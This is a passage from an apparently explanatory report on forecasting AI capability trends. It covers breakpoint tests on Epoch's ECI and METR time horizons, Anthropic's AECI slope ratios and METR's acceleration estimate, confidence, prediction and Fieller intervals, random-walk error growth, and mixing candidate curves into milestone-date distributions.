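The breakpoint's 90% interval runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending more than three weeks before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which Epoch AI considers the likely cause. The fitted line bends early because it is connected and can't jump, so it has to start climbing before the jump. In September 2026 Epoch fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other at 132.6, a jump of almost five points. Extended backwards, the reasoning line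 meets the other in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. The date of a fitted bend is therefore weak evidence of its cause when the level may have jumped.

The breakpoint in METR's series is less settled. Epoch found a 40% steeper slope in it from October 2024, while METR's own 2025 paper split the series at the start of 2024. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* tried a piecewise fit, and one reader replied that the break could safely be placed as late as mid-2024 if that matched what people knew about the period. Choosing a date by looking at the chart is also a search, and it is harder to correct for because nobody has counted how many dates the person considered.

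### Eight curves on four metrics

Epoch AI's first study compared only two trend shapes and left out smooth acceleration. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight. One was a straight line, and another, the "reasoning split", was a pair of unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. In a third, BIC determined whether the trend had no breakpoint or one. The other five were smooth curves with progressively faster growth, ending with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

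Epoch fitted them to four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch compared the curves with an expanding-window test, which measures how well each would have predicted later data. It fitted every curve to the data up to a cutoff, such as June 2024 for the ECI, and measured the errors on the models that followed. Then it added one observation, refitted and measured again, until the data ran out. A curve that bends to follow noise does badly on this test because the noise doesn't continue. Before comparing the curves, Epoch chose errors over the next six months as its main score. It also prepared each dataset in four ways, one of which fills in the days between releases so that a burst of launches doesn't look like faster progress.

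A straight line fit the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index worse than the alternatives. Across the three, the best fit came from separating reasoning models from non-reasoning models, which showed a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep as that of the non-reasoning models. For any single metric, though, several smooth accelerating curves fit about as well. Epoch concluded that it could not determine a growth rate, which seriously limits forecasting because these curves diverge soon after the data end.

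The split also relies on hindsight. In June 2024 there were no reasoning models to fit a line to, and nobody knew that this would be the division that mattered. The categories are also blurry, because developers began using more computing power to produce answers, training more by trial and reward (reinforcement learning), and having models write out their reasoning, all within a few months of each other.

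WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its trend best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on these conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change in the trend.

### September's line and November's record

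The rate of 14 points a year comes from September 2026, when Epoch updated its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models using only the ECI. Non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year. The trend line for reasoning models predicted a score of 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. That interval is a range for the next record model, including its scatter around the line.

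By late August the trend line had reached 165, but the record was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had set on 9 June, so a sceptic could have argued that progress was slowing. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166 in September, almost exactly on trend, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. The November score was six points, or five months, ahead of the trend line and at the upper edge of the interval.

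However, Epoch had changed its method a few days before, and Astra's score had gone up by three points in the meantime. If Fable 5.2 gained as much from the changes, its score under the old method would be about 171, well inside the interval. A single record set under a new method is weak evidence that the trend's slope has changed.

### One slope ratio through 2026

The most closely watched estimate of a trend change concerns Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in April, reports the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. It uses an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and METR calls this version AECI. According to a reader's summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and shares too few results with Epoch's public data for the two scales to be comparable. Anthropic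 divides the series at an earlier model and takes the ratio of the slopes on either side.

The table follows that estimate. AECI points are per year.

| Date | Data | Breakpoint | Slope before and after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | Claude models up to Mythos Preview | Opus 4.5 | 15.5 and 28.8 | 1.86 |
| 7 April 2026 | Same | Opus 4.6 | 15.7 and 67.4 | 4.28 |
| April 2026 (Opus 4.7 card) | Eight record models up to Opus 4.6 | None | 13.6 throughout | No new ratio |
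| 28 May 2026 (Opus 4.8 card) | Opus 4.8 set no record | None | None given | No new ratio |
| About the end of September 2026 (Opus 5.5 card) | Not public | None given | None given | At least 1.5 |
| Before November 2026 (a Haiku card) | Not public | None given | None given | About 1.7 |
| 5 November 2026 (METR) | Claude models, including unreleased ones | October 2025 | Not public | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

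*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis on a forecasting blog, brought the April ratios to wider notice. The ratios of 1.86 and 4.28 differ because so few models came after each breakpoint. Only Mythos Preview came after Opus 4.6, so the later slope is based on the score gain between two models released two months apart. A one-point error in Mythos Preview's score would change that ratio by about 0.4. With the break at Opus 4.5, two later models determine the slope, and the same error changes the ratio by about 0.14. Mythos Preview's score was also unusually uncertain because most of the benchmarks in the index were easy for it.

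Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. According to its card, Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the old trend, within the error bars, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* took this as a sign that Mythos had not sped up Anthropic's research enough to lift the next model. Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of the ratio because it had set no record, and Anthropic (2026) found in May that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier either.

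That rule is reasonable, but it means that a model far above the old line can raise the ratio while a model on the line can never lower it. Months without a record don't lower it either, unless the analyst also counts the days between records, as one of Epoch's four datasets does by carrying the standing record forward.

The estimate of the earlier slope also changed. The Mythos Preview card gave 15.7 points a year for models up to Opus 4.6, while the Opus 4.7 card gave 13.6 for what looks like the same span. Mythos Preview shouldn't affect the earlier slope, because when only one model follows the breakpoint, the later piece of the line can pass straight through it. The scores or the selection of models must therefore have changed. Dividing April's 28.8 by 13.6 raises the ratio from 1.86 to 2.1, even though the estimate of recent progress is the same.

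### What each story predicted

In April, nobody could have distinguished a one-time jump in capability from a change in the trend's slope. The table projects each possibility forward, in AECI points above the old trend line. The first column keeps the 5.8-point lead constant, and the other two use the slopes in the Mythos Preview card.

| Date | Jump in level | Bend at Opus 4.5 | Bend at Opus 4.6 |
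|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 8.6 |
| 31 May 2026 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 16 |
| 31 July 2026 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 25 |
| 31 October 2026 | 5.8 | 12.4 | 38 |

The jump and the milder bend were only a point apart by the end of May. By October they differed by more than six points, so a few record models from late summer would have been enough to decide between them. The public could not examine any such models from Anthropic, but METR could.

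### METR's estimate with unreleased models

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed employees. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, found that AECI scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The Indian Express reported that the models behind the acceleration included three unreleased ones, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October.

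The internal models are the main evidence against a one-off jump. Zvi Mowshowitz granted in his newsletter, thezvi, that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single step at Mythos with the trend otherwise unchanged. With the internal models added, the scores kept rising further above the old line. At 1.9 times an old rate of 13.6 to 15.7 points a year, they would have been 12 to 14 points above the old line after a year, which is close to what the bend at Opus 4.5 implied, while the ratio of 4.28 was far too high.

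METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 or 3, a wider range than its interval. The interval describes the fit to AECI, and the wider range also allows for doubts about what AECI measures. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration then under way. A forecaster working from public documents in August therefore had an estimate that was probably too low and no way to correct it.

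Outsiders still can't check the ratio, because without the scores they can't refit the slopes or try another breakpoint. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to verify.

Epoch's public table allows a partial check. It covers all developers and ends in August, with its last record in June. The check fits two connected line segments to the table's 13 record-setting reasoning models, trying the breakpoint at six different releases.

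| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 12.9 | 14.9 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 12.6 | 15.6 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 12.5 | 17.0 | 1.36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 12.8 | 17.7 | 1.37 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 13.4 | 19.9 | 1.49 |

Every ratio is above 1, but none reaches 1.5, the lower end of METR's interval. The strongest bend is two standard errors from zero, which is not significant with 13 points, even if the forecaster had chosen the breakpoint in advance. As with Anthropic's figures, the ratio tends to be larger for later breakpoints, which leave fewer models to check it against. The public data up to June are compatible with either a modest industry-wide speed-up or none.

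Part of the disagreement with METR may be real, since Anthropic could be speeding up more than its competitors or catching up with them. The two indexes also weight skills differently. One explanation Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index has more agentic coding (programming tasks that a model carries out on its own over many steps), while Epoch's has more mathematics.

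### Other ways to get a steeper line

A real change in a trend may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The post argued that developers had only recently begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, and that this spending can grow much faster than total spending only while it is a small share of the total. On this account, the faster growth is a one-time jump in level spread over two or three years.

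In its report, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration since October 2025. It attributed most of the present speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, which could well continue. But METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and readers can't tell from the public version what those causes were or whether they will continue.

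In spring, AI's help with research had looked too small to explain the bend in the trend. *Overview*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic credited the bend to advances by human researchers. Anthropic's staff said Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Todd cited an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that the true gain was nearer 1.6 times. Overall progress would speed up by less than that, because research also needs compute. By November, staff were reporting a gain of about twelve times from the strongest internal model. Such surveys tend to exaggerate, but a threefold rise in the same kind of answer is some evidence that the gain grew.

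Another explanation is that developers train on what the tests measure. Epoch pointed out that its three accelerating metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, and developers have explicitly targeted them. The exception, WeirdML V2, fits this explanation. METR has the same concern about AECI, and lists the index's focus on checkable tasks among the reasons why the estimate might be too high. The list appears in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of part of the report.

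However, METR also thought, in the same list, that growth in AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. An acceleration can also be real even if it comes from targeted training. If models are improving twice as fast at programming, a forecast about programming should use the faster rate, but a forecast about work that nobody can grade automatically should not.

METR also warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The ratio divides the later growth rate by the early one, so a slow start inflates it. If the early rate had been 20% higher, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.6.

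### Could the scale itself create a bend?

The scale of METR's chart may also be uneven. Fithian and Drew Nguyen, both statisticians at Berkeley, found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 was easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their fuller model uses item response theory, as the ECI does. It sets the log-odds of success equal to a system's ability minus a multiple of the task's difficulty, and it links difficulty to human working time with a flexible curve instead of METR's straight line.

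Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models on four and predicted results on the fifth. The flexible curve beat the straight one on all twelve of their accuracy scores. Most of the improvement came from six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, a range in which the time a task takes humans is a weak predictor of its difficulty.

The frontier crossed that stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the end of 2024, which is also when analysts place the bend. An easy stretch makes horizons grow quickly while models are crossing it and more slowly afterwards, but in METR's data growth has been faster since 2024 than before. So the uneven scale would tend to hide some of an acceleration after 2024 and is unlikely to have created it. It could still shift the fitted breakpoint, because some of the re-estimated horizons for those six systems fall outside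 METR's 95% intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian also defend METR's chart. Their estimates of each system's ability, rescaled to fit METR's axis, almost exactly reproduced METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). METR's curve for each system uses that system's results on every task, so a flat stretch in the middle has little effect on the overall score. They do not dispute the exponential growth either, since their estimates, like the ECI, do not use release dates.

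They are more concerned about the future. No one knows how task difficulty for AI rises with human completion time beyond the 30 hours that current tasks cover. If METR adds week-long tasks that turn out to be no harder for AI than day-long ones, time horizons will jump even if AI keeps improving at the same pace, and a breakpoint test will show an acceleration.

### Fixing the test before the next model

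Most of these disputes arose because people chose the test after seeing the data. A forecaster can avoid this by writing down the choices in advance: the metric and its version, whose models count, whether a model that sets no record counts, which curves will be compared, how the comparison will treat a jump in level, and the date of any suspected break. A forecaster who has no suspected date must search for one, and should then use the higher threshold for a searched breakpoint.

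When the results come in, the forecaster should publish the ratio for every plausible breakpoint, with the number of models after each. Because Anthropic gave both 1.86 and 4.28, readers could tell that a single model was responsible for the difference. Anyone who saw only 4.28 would have expected a much faster trend. A ratio whose later slope is fitted to fewer than three models can go in the table, but the forecast shouldn't rely on it.

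The forecaster should also state which future values would distinguish between the possible explanations. For example, Claude Fable 5.2's ECI score of 174 in November 2026 has three possible explanations, each with a different prediction for 12 May 2027. If the record was a lucky score or a product of the new method, and the September trend line still holds, the frontier should be near 175. If the level jumped but the old slope of 14 points a year continues, it should be near 181. If the whole industry is now improving at 1.9 times the old rate, it should be near 187.

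Scores scatter by about 1.2 points around the trend, which is small enough to tell the three predictions apart. A score below 178 would favour the old line, and one above 184 would favour the faster slope. The forecaster should take the record model released closest to that date and adjust the predictions to its release day, because a record that has stood for months would make progress look slower than it is. Epoch would also have to keep its method fixed until then, or publish the old and new scores together, since a three-point revision is half the distance between neighbouring predictions.

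## Turning a trend into a milestone date with an interval

Once a forecaster has chosen the data, the window and the slope, calculating the milestone date takes one line of arithmetic. The interval is harder to calculate because the starting level, the slope, the shape of the curve and future events are all uncertain, and each can move the date. The usual formulas cover only some of these uncertainties.

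### A working month, counted from February 2026

The milestone in this example is a time horizon of 167 hours, roughly a month of work for one person. METR chose it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the revised version of the paper that introduced the time horizon. New employees finish learning the job and start to be useful after about a month. A month may also be long enough to write a large application or found a startup.

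The calculation starts from Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, at its corrected horizon of 12 hours. Reaching 167 hours takes log₂(167/12), or 3.8, more doublings, so the milestone date is 3.8 doubling times after the start. The table gives dates for the three doubling times in METR's January 2026 release, starting from 12 hours and from each end of METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6.

| Doubling time | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours | Starting from 5.3 hours |
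|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (fit from 2019) | February 2028 | October 2026 | October 2028 |
| 131 days (fit from 2023) | June 2027 | July 2026 | November 2027 |
| 89 days (fit from 2024) | January 2027 | June 2026 | April 2027 |

Changing the window moves the date by 13 months, and changing the starting level moves it by 16 months even with the doubling time fixed at 131 days. Several of the early dates have already passed, but nobody can tell whether a model had reached 167 hours by then, because METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours.

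The starting level also depends on how the analyst fits the success curve. METR normally gives each model its own slope. When METR predicted results on task families it had held out, using the same slope for every model worked best, and Fithian and Nguyen found the same on 11 of their 12 accuracy scores. A shared slope puts Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours, which moves the milestone date from June to August 2027.

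Counting forward to a milestone from the trend line is better than counting from a single model. The line is fitted to all the models, so its value at the newest date is less uncertain than the newest measurement.

### Two intervals around a line

Suppose a forecaster has data on 12 frontier models, one per quarter up to February 2026. The fitted time horizon doubles every 131 days and is 12 hours at the newest model's release. The typical model lies half a doubling from the fitted line, a factor of 1.4. The release dates in METR's data are less regular, but the arithmetic is the same.

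A confidence interval is a range for the line itself. At time t it is

(a + bt) ± q s √(1/n + (t − t̄)²/S)

A prediction interval is a range for a new model's score, which will have its own scatter around the line:

(a + bt) ± q s √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/S)

Here n is the number of models, t̄ is their average release date and S is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The scatter s is 0.5 doublings, and q comes from Student's t distribution (2.23 for a 95% interval with 12 points). The term 1/n reflects uncertainty in the line's overall height, and the next term reflects uncertainty in its slope and grows with distance from t̄. The extra 1 in the second formula does not shrink as the forecaster adds models.

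In February 2026 the trend line's confidence interval is 7.9 to 18 hours, far narrower than METR's interval for Opus 4.6 alone. By June 2027 the line reaches 167 hours, with a confidence interval of 80 to 350 hours and a prediction interval of 57 to 490 hours.

The formulas assume that the models' errors are independent. If METR has overestimated how long its longest tasks take humans, the estimates for all the newest models are too high and the true interval is wider.

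### From a band to a date

The intervals above are ranges of hours at a fixed date, but a milestone forecast needs a range of dates at a fixed number of hours. The forecaster gets this range from the same band by keeping every date at which the band contains 167 hours. In the 12-model example, this gives February to November 2027 for the confidence band and December 2026 to January 2028 for the prediction band.

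Neither range is symmetric around June 2027, because t* = (M − a)/b divides by the slope. Equal errors in the slope therefore produce unequal errors in the date. Suppose the slope is 2.8 doublings a year, give or take 0.8. Growing by 3.8 doublings would take 16 months at the central slope, 13 months at 3.6 doublings a year, and 23 months at 2.0.

Reading the band sideways is equivalent to a method that the statistician Edgar Fieller worked out in the 1940s for the ratio of two uncertain quantities. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, states that the interval has two finite ends only if the denominator differs significantly from zero. For a milestone date, the denominator is the slope, so data consistent with a flat trend are also consistent with the milestone never arriving.

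The table applies Fieller's method to shorter windows. It keeps the scatter at 0.5 and uses the 89-day doubling time for the short fits.

| Models in the fit | Earliest date | Central date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (131 days) | February 2027 | June 2027 | November 2027 |
| 5 (89 days) | July 2026 | January 2027 | June 2028 |
| 4 (89 days) | May 2026 | January 2027 | 2046 |
| 3 (89 days) | Already past | January 2027 | None |

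With four models, the slope is only just significantly different from zero, and the upper limit is 2046. With three models, there is no upper limit, and the confidence set has two pieces. One covers every date from December 2025 onward. The other covers dates before the first of the three models, because a falling trend would have crossed 167 hours before then. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) uses simple drawings to show why such sets are correct, though they look absurd, and why in the worst case the set is the whole real line.

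Many analysts use the delta method, which approximates the date as a linear function of a and b. Its interval is always symmetric and finite. With 12 models it runs from January to November 2027, almost the same as Fieller's. With five models its upper limit is September 2027, eight months before Fieller's. Franz cites a theorem that any method that always returns a bounded interval for a ratio can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrary amount. Reporting a date only when its interval is finite has the same fault.

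Simulation is easier to extend. The forecaster draws thousands of pairs of a and b from their joint distribution, computes a date from each pair and reads off the percentiles. The draws must be joint because the errors in a and b are linked. With time counted from the newest model, a steeper fitted line also starts from a higher level, so both errors move the date in the same direction. Draws with a slope of zero or less should count as "never". The formula gives negative slopes a date in the past, so a program that doesn't check for them will sort them among the earliest arrivals.

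### Errors that fade and errors that accumulate

So far we have assumed a fixed line with random errors around it. Under this assumption, a model above the line doesn't make the next one any more likely to be above it, and results always return to the same line. This is reasonable for measurement noise but less so for a new training method, whose benefit later models keep.

The alternative is a random walk with drift:

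yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Each step adds an average gain μ, called the drift, and a random shock n with standard deviation s. The series has no tendency to return to its earlier trend line, so each shock raises or lowers every later value. This is the local linear trend model described earlier, with the measurement noise and slope shocks both set to zero.

The forecast for T steps ahead is the latest value plus T times the estimated drift, and its error has two parts:

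error = T(μ − μ̂) + (the sum of T future shocks)

The estimated drift μ̂ is the average of the last m changes, so its variance is s²/m. Multiplying an error by T multiplies its variance by T², which makes the first part's variance s²T²/m. The T future shocks are independent, so their variances add up to s²T. Past and future shocks are independent of each other too, so the total is

s²(T + T²/m)

The T term would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The T²/m term comes from estimating the drift, and it equals the T term when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover.

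In the example, T is 5.45 quarters and m is 11. If the quarterly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the variance is 0.25 × 8.15, or 2.04. The standard deviation is then 1.43 doublings and the 95% interval is about ±3.2, roughly twice the ±1.5 of the fixed line's prediction interval. The 167-hour milestone now falls within the band from September 2026 to October 2029. The central date is still June 2027, but the interval is wider because the same 0.5 now measures shocks that accumulate, where before it measured scatter that fades.

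The random walk also relies heavily on the newest measurement. It starts from that value, and its drift depends only on the first and last values, because the changes between them add up to their difference. If the newest horizon is one doubling too high, the random walk's forecast 5.45 quarters ahead is 1.5 doublings too high, while the fitted line's is 0.5 too high. The newest value in this series has an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is a strong reason to allow for measurement noise as well as shocks.

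If the drift also changes by a random step each quarter, with variance v, the forecast variance T quarters ahead gains a third term, vT(T − 1)(2T − 1)/6, which grows roughly with the cube of T. Steps of a tenth of the drift would add 8% to the variance five quarters ahead and 40% three years ahead.

### Fifty-three technologies

The best evidence on which kind of error to expect comes from *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). Farmer and Lafond collected cost histories for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, industrial chemicals, televisions and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. That removed nuclear power and crude oil, among others, so the results apply to technologies already known to be improving.

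They then took each past year in turn, estimated the drift from the five yearly changes before it, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. They also had to estimate the noise in each series from five changes, which in theory multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 2 for m = 5 changes.

The errors grew with the horizon almost exactly as T + T²/m predicts, but the squared errors were about twice what the model with independent shocks implied.

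Farmer and Lafond attributed the gap to correlated shocks, with good years tending to follow good years. They extended the model so that each change includes a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. With θ set to 0.63, the model matched the errors at nearly every horizon, and the errors fitted a Student's t distribution. The evidence for 0.63 itself is weaker because they chose it to fit the forecast errors. Averaging direct estimates from the individual series gave 0.25, which their tests rejected. The series were too short to resolve the difference, and the higher value may be compensating for other faults in the model.

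In the 167-hour example, a θ of 0.63 widens the random walk's interval by another 31%, to about ±4.2 doublings.

For these technologies, forecast errors kept falling as the window of past data grew from 4 to 16 years. This is some support for METR's slower trend from 2019, although the compute series of the 2010s show that an old growth rate can fail badly when the pace has changed.

Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. The yearly noise was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement, both on a natural-log scale, and this linear fit explained 87% of the variation in noise between technologies. The time horizon grows more than twice as fast as DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the set. The relation may not hold that far outside the data, but if it did, quarterly shocks would be about one doubling, twice the 0.5 assumed here.

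For comparison, Farmer and Lafond based their main example, a forecast of solar panel prices, on 33 years of data. Prices had fallen about 10% a year, but the forecast still included a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### What published intervals leave out

METR's interval for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days. Multiplying it by 3.8 doublings puts the milestone between March and October 2027. METR's bootstrap accounts only for error from the choice of tasks and runs, so this range doesn't allow for future shocks, a different curve or a different set of models.

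*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, does the opposite. It extends METR's trends to 8, 40, 167 and 2,000 hours, resampling the models 10,000 times and leaving out those above 16 hours. The paper notes that its bands reflect variation across models, not uncertainty in the tasks. The two intervals measure different things, so the narrower one is not necessarily more precise.

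*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's 2025 paper, perturbed the tasks, runs, models, statistical settings and human times 10,000 times each and reported an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030 for the 167-hour milestone. Extrapolating only the 2024 and 2025 trend would have moved the date to 2027 or even late 2026, but METR had little confidence in a trend based on seven frontier models. METR warned that the interval leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, and attributed most of its uncertainty to these two omissions. Less than a year later, extrapolating from Opus 4.6 at the slow 196-day doubling time gave February 2028, before the interval began.

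*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extrapolates its capability scale to October 2028 and converts the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval spans 3.5 doublings, even without allowing for any change of pace.

The pace did change. If the time horizon trend had steepened by the factor of 1.9 that METR found for Anthropic's models, the doubling time would be 69 days instead of 131, and the milestone would have arrived in late October 2026. Resampling tasks from the older data could not have produced that date.

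The shape of the curve can matter even more. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 131 days. The 167-hour milestone moves only from June to April 2027, but the doublings speed up until the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029. With a 20% reduction, that happens in November 2027. METR's Thomas Kwa sees a good argument that an AI able to do everything people do would have an infinite horizon, so this result may not be a flaw in the model. Kwa also pointed out that a single parameter of this kind in the AI Futures Project's timelines model can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to estimate it.

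### Four curves through the same data

Moss's reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested how well the data determine the shape of the trend. METR estimates the horizons first and then the trend, whereas Moss fitted everything together with a Bayesian item response model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Moss modelled AI models' ability over time as a straight line (exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law or a saturating curve.

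All four curves fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting held-out data differed by at most about six points, and by about three when Moss added METR's older measurements. Their forecasts differed much more. The table shows each curve's average date with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval).

| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
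| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic give dates ten months apart for the one-month milestone and two and a half years apart for the 125-year milestone. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

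The one-month dates look late beside June 2027, although Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months matches METR's 131 days. Part of the difference is probably the definition of a month. If the trend reaches a working month of 167 hours in September 2028, a 4.3-month doubling time puts it at about one hour in February 2026, when METR's record was already five or six. If it instead reaches a calendar month of 730 hours in September 2028, it would have been at about five hours in February 2026, which fits much better. Going from 167 to 730 hours takes 2.1 more doublings, or nine months, so forecasters need to check which definition each milestone date uses before comparing them.

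The date also depends on the required success rate. At 80% success, Moss's straight-line trend reaches a one-month horizon in February 2029 for a task of typical difficulty, but in October 2030 for a task drawn at random, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy tasks raise it. Moss first argued that, for this reason, METR's published 80% horizons were about ten times too long. A METR researcher replied that METR's curve already averages over easy and hard tasks, and Moss withdrew the claim that METR had measured the typical case. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, so both the size and the direction of the correction are unsettled.

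Moss considers all the intervals in the table too narrow, because the analysis treats the human working times as exact.

### One distribution from several curves and windows

A forecaster who can't choose between curves or windows can mix them. The forecaster gives each candidate a weight, picks one at random according to the weights, simulates a future path from it with shocks included, and records the date when the path reaches the milestone. Repeating this thousands of times produces a single distribution of dates.

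For the 167-hour example, the table mixes METR's three windows with equal weights. Each row is a random walk that starts at 12 hours, with quarterly shocks of 0.5 doublings and a drift estimated from 28, 11 or 8 past quarters. The percentiles give the dates by which the horizon has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being at or above 167 hours.

| Window | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 (196 days) | April 2027 | February 2028 | October 2029 |
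| From 2023 (131 days) | December 2026 | June 2027 | July 2028 |
| From 2024 (89 days) | September 2026 | January 2027 | July 2027 |
| Equal mix | November 2026 | June 2027 | December 2028 |

Averaging the 10% dates and the 90% dates across the rows gives an interval of about 20 months. The mix spans 25 months because it also includes the differences between the windows. Recording the first time each path reaches 167 hours would make the dates slightly earlier.

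Changing the weights has a modest effect here. Giving half the weight to the window from 2024, a third to the one from 2023 and a sixth to the one from 2019 brings the median forward by two months, to April 2027. Allowing a small chance that the milestone is never reached has a larger effect. Giving 5% of the weight to a curve that levels off below 167 hours moves the 90% date from December 2028 to August 2029, and at 10% or more there is no 90% date. The average date doesn't exist once "never" has any weight, so percentiles are the only sensible summary.

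The same method works for curves. An equal mix of Moss's three rising curves would give an interval of roughly April 2027 to March 2029 for reaching the one-month horizon. That is about 23 months wide, compared with 14 months for the straight line alone.

How to set the weights is disputed. One argument for weighting by fit is that the weights should reflect the data, and this argument is overwhelming when a curve clearly fails. For example, METR's data rule out a time horizon that grows by a fixed number of minutes each year, so that curve should not get equal weight. Weighting by fit also limits the forecaster's freedom to favour a preferred answer.

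Weighting curves by their held-out score works badly when they all fit well. A common rule converts a gap of d points in the score into odds of eᵈ to 1, so six points becomes about 400 to 1 and three points about 20 to 1. Moss regarded such gaps as a tie, so the weights would depend mostly on noise. The score also measures how well the curves describe years in which they nearly agree, while the forecast depends on years in which they diverge. Epoch had the same difficulty when comparing eight curves, because several accelerating shapes did about equally well on any one metric.

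Goodness of fit isn't comparable between a trend fitted to data from 2024 onward and one fitted from 2019 onward, because the data differ. The shorter window will usually look better because there is less data to fit. A fair comparison scores both trends on the same later AI models, held out from both fits.

Weighting the candidate curves equally avoids false precision, but the resulting forecast depends on which curves the forecaster lists. Two of Moss's three rising curves accelerate, so equal weights put two-thirds of the probability on acceleration, and adding a third accelerating curve would raise it to three-quarters without any new evidence. A better method divides the weight first among broad possibilities (steady growth, faster growth, a ceiling) and then among the curves within each. The weights on the broad possibilities are then an explicit judgment that readers can replace with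 their own.

Mixing candidate forecasts can't remove errors they share. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Moore's law, in which costs fall steadily with time, and Wright's law, in which costs fall with cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Exponentials fitted to overlapping stretches of one METR series have far more in common than those two laws. The mixed interval therefore allows for disagreement between windows, but not for an error in the human times or a change of pace that would shift all the fits together.

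## Testing a forecasting method against the past

The width of a milestone interval depends on assumptions about shocks and weights, which a good fit to past data can't confirm. A back-test checks these assumptions by forecasting from a past date. The forecaster refits the method on the data available then, forecasts a later value and compares it with the outcome. Repeating this for many dates shows how large the errors usually are, whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low, and whether the intervals are wide enough.

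The rules for choosing the window, the curve and the models to include are part of the method, so the forecaster has to apply them unchanged at every date.

### A small back-test on METR's horizons

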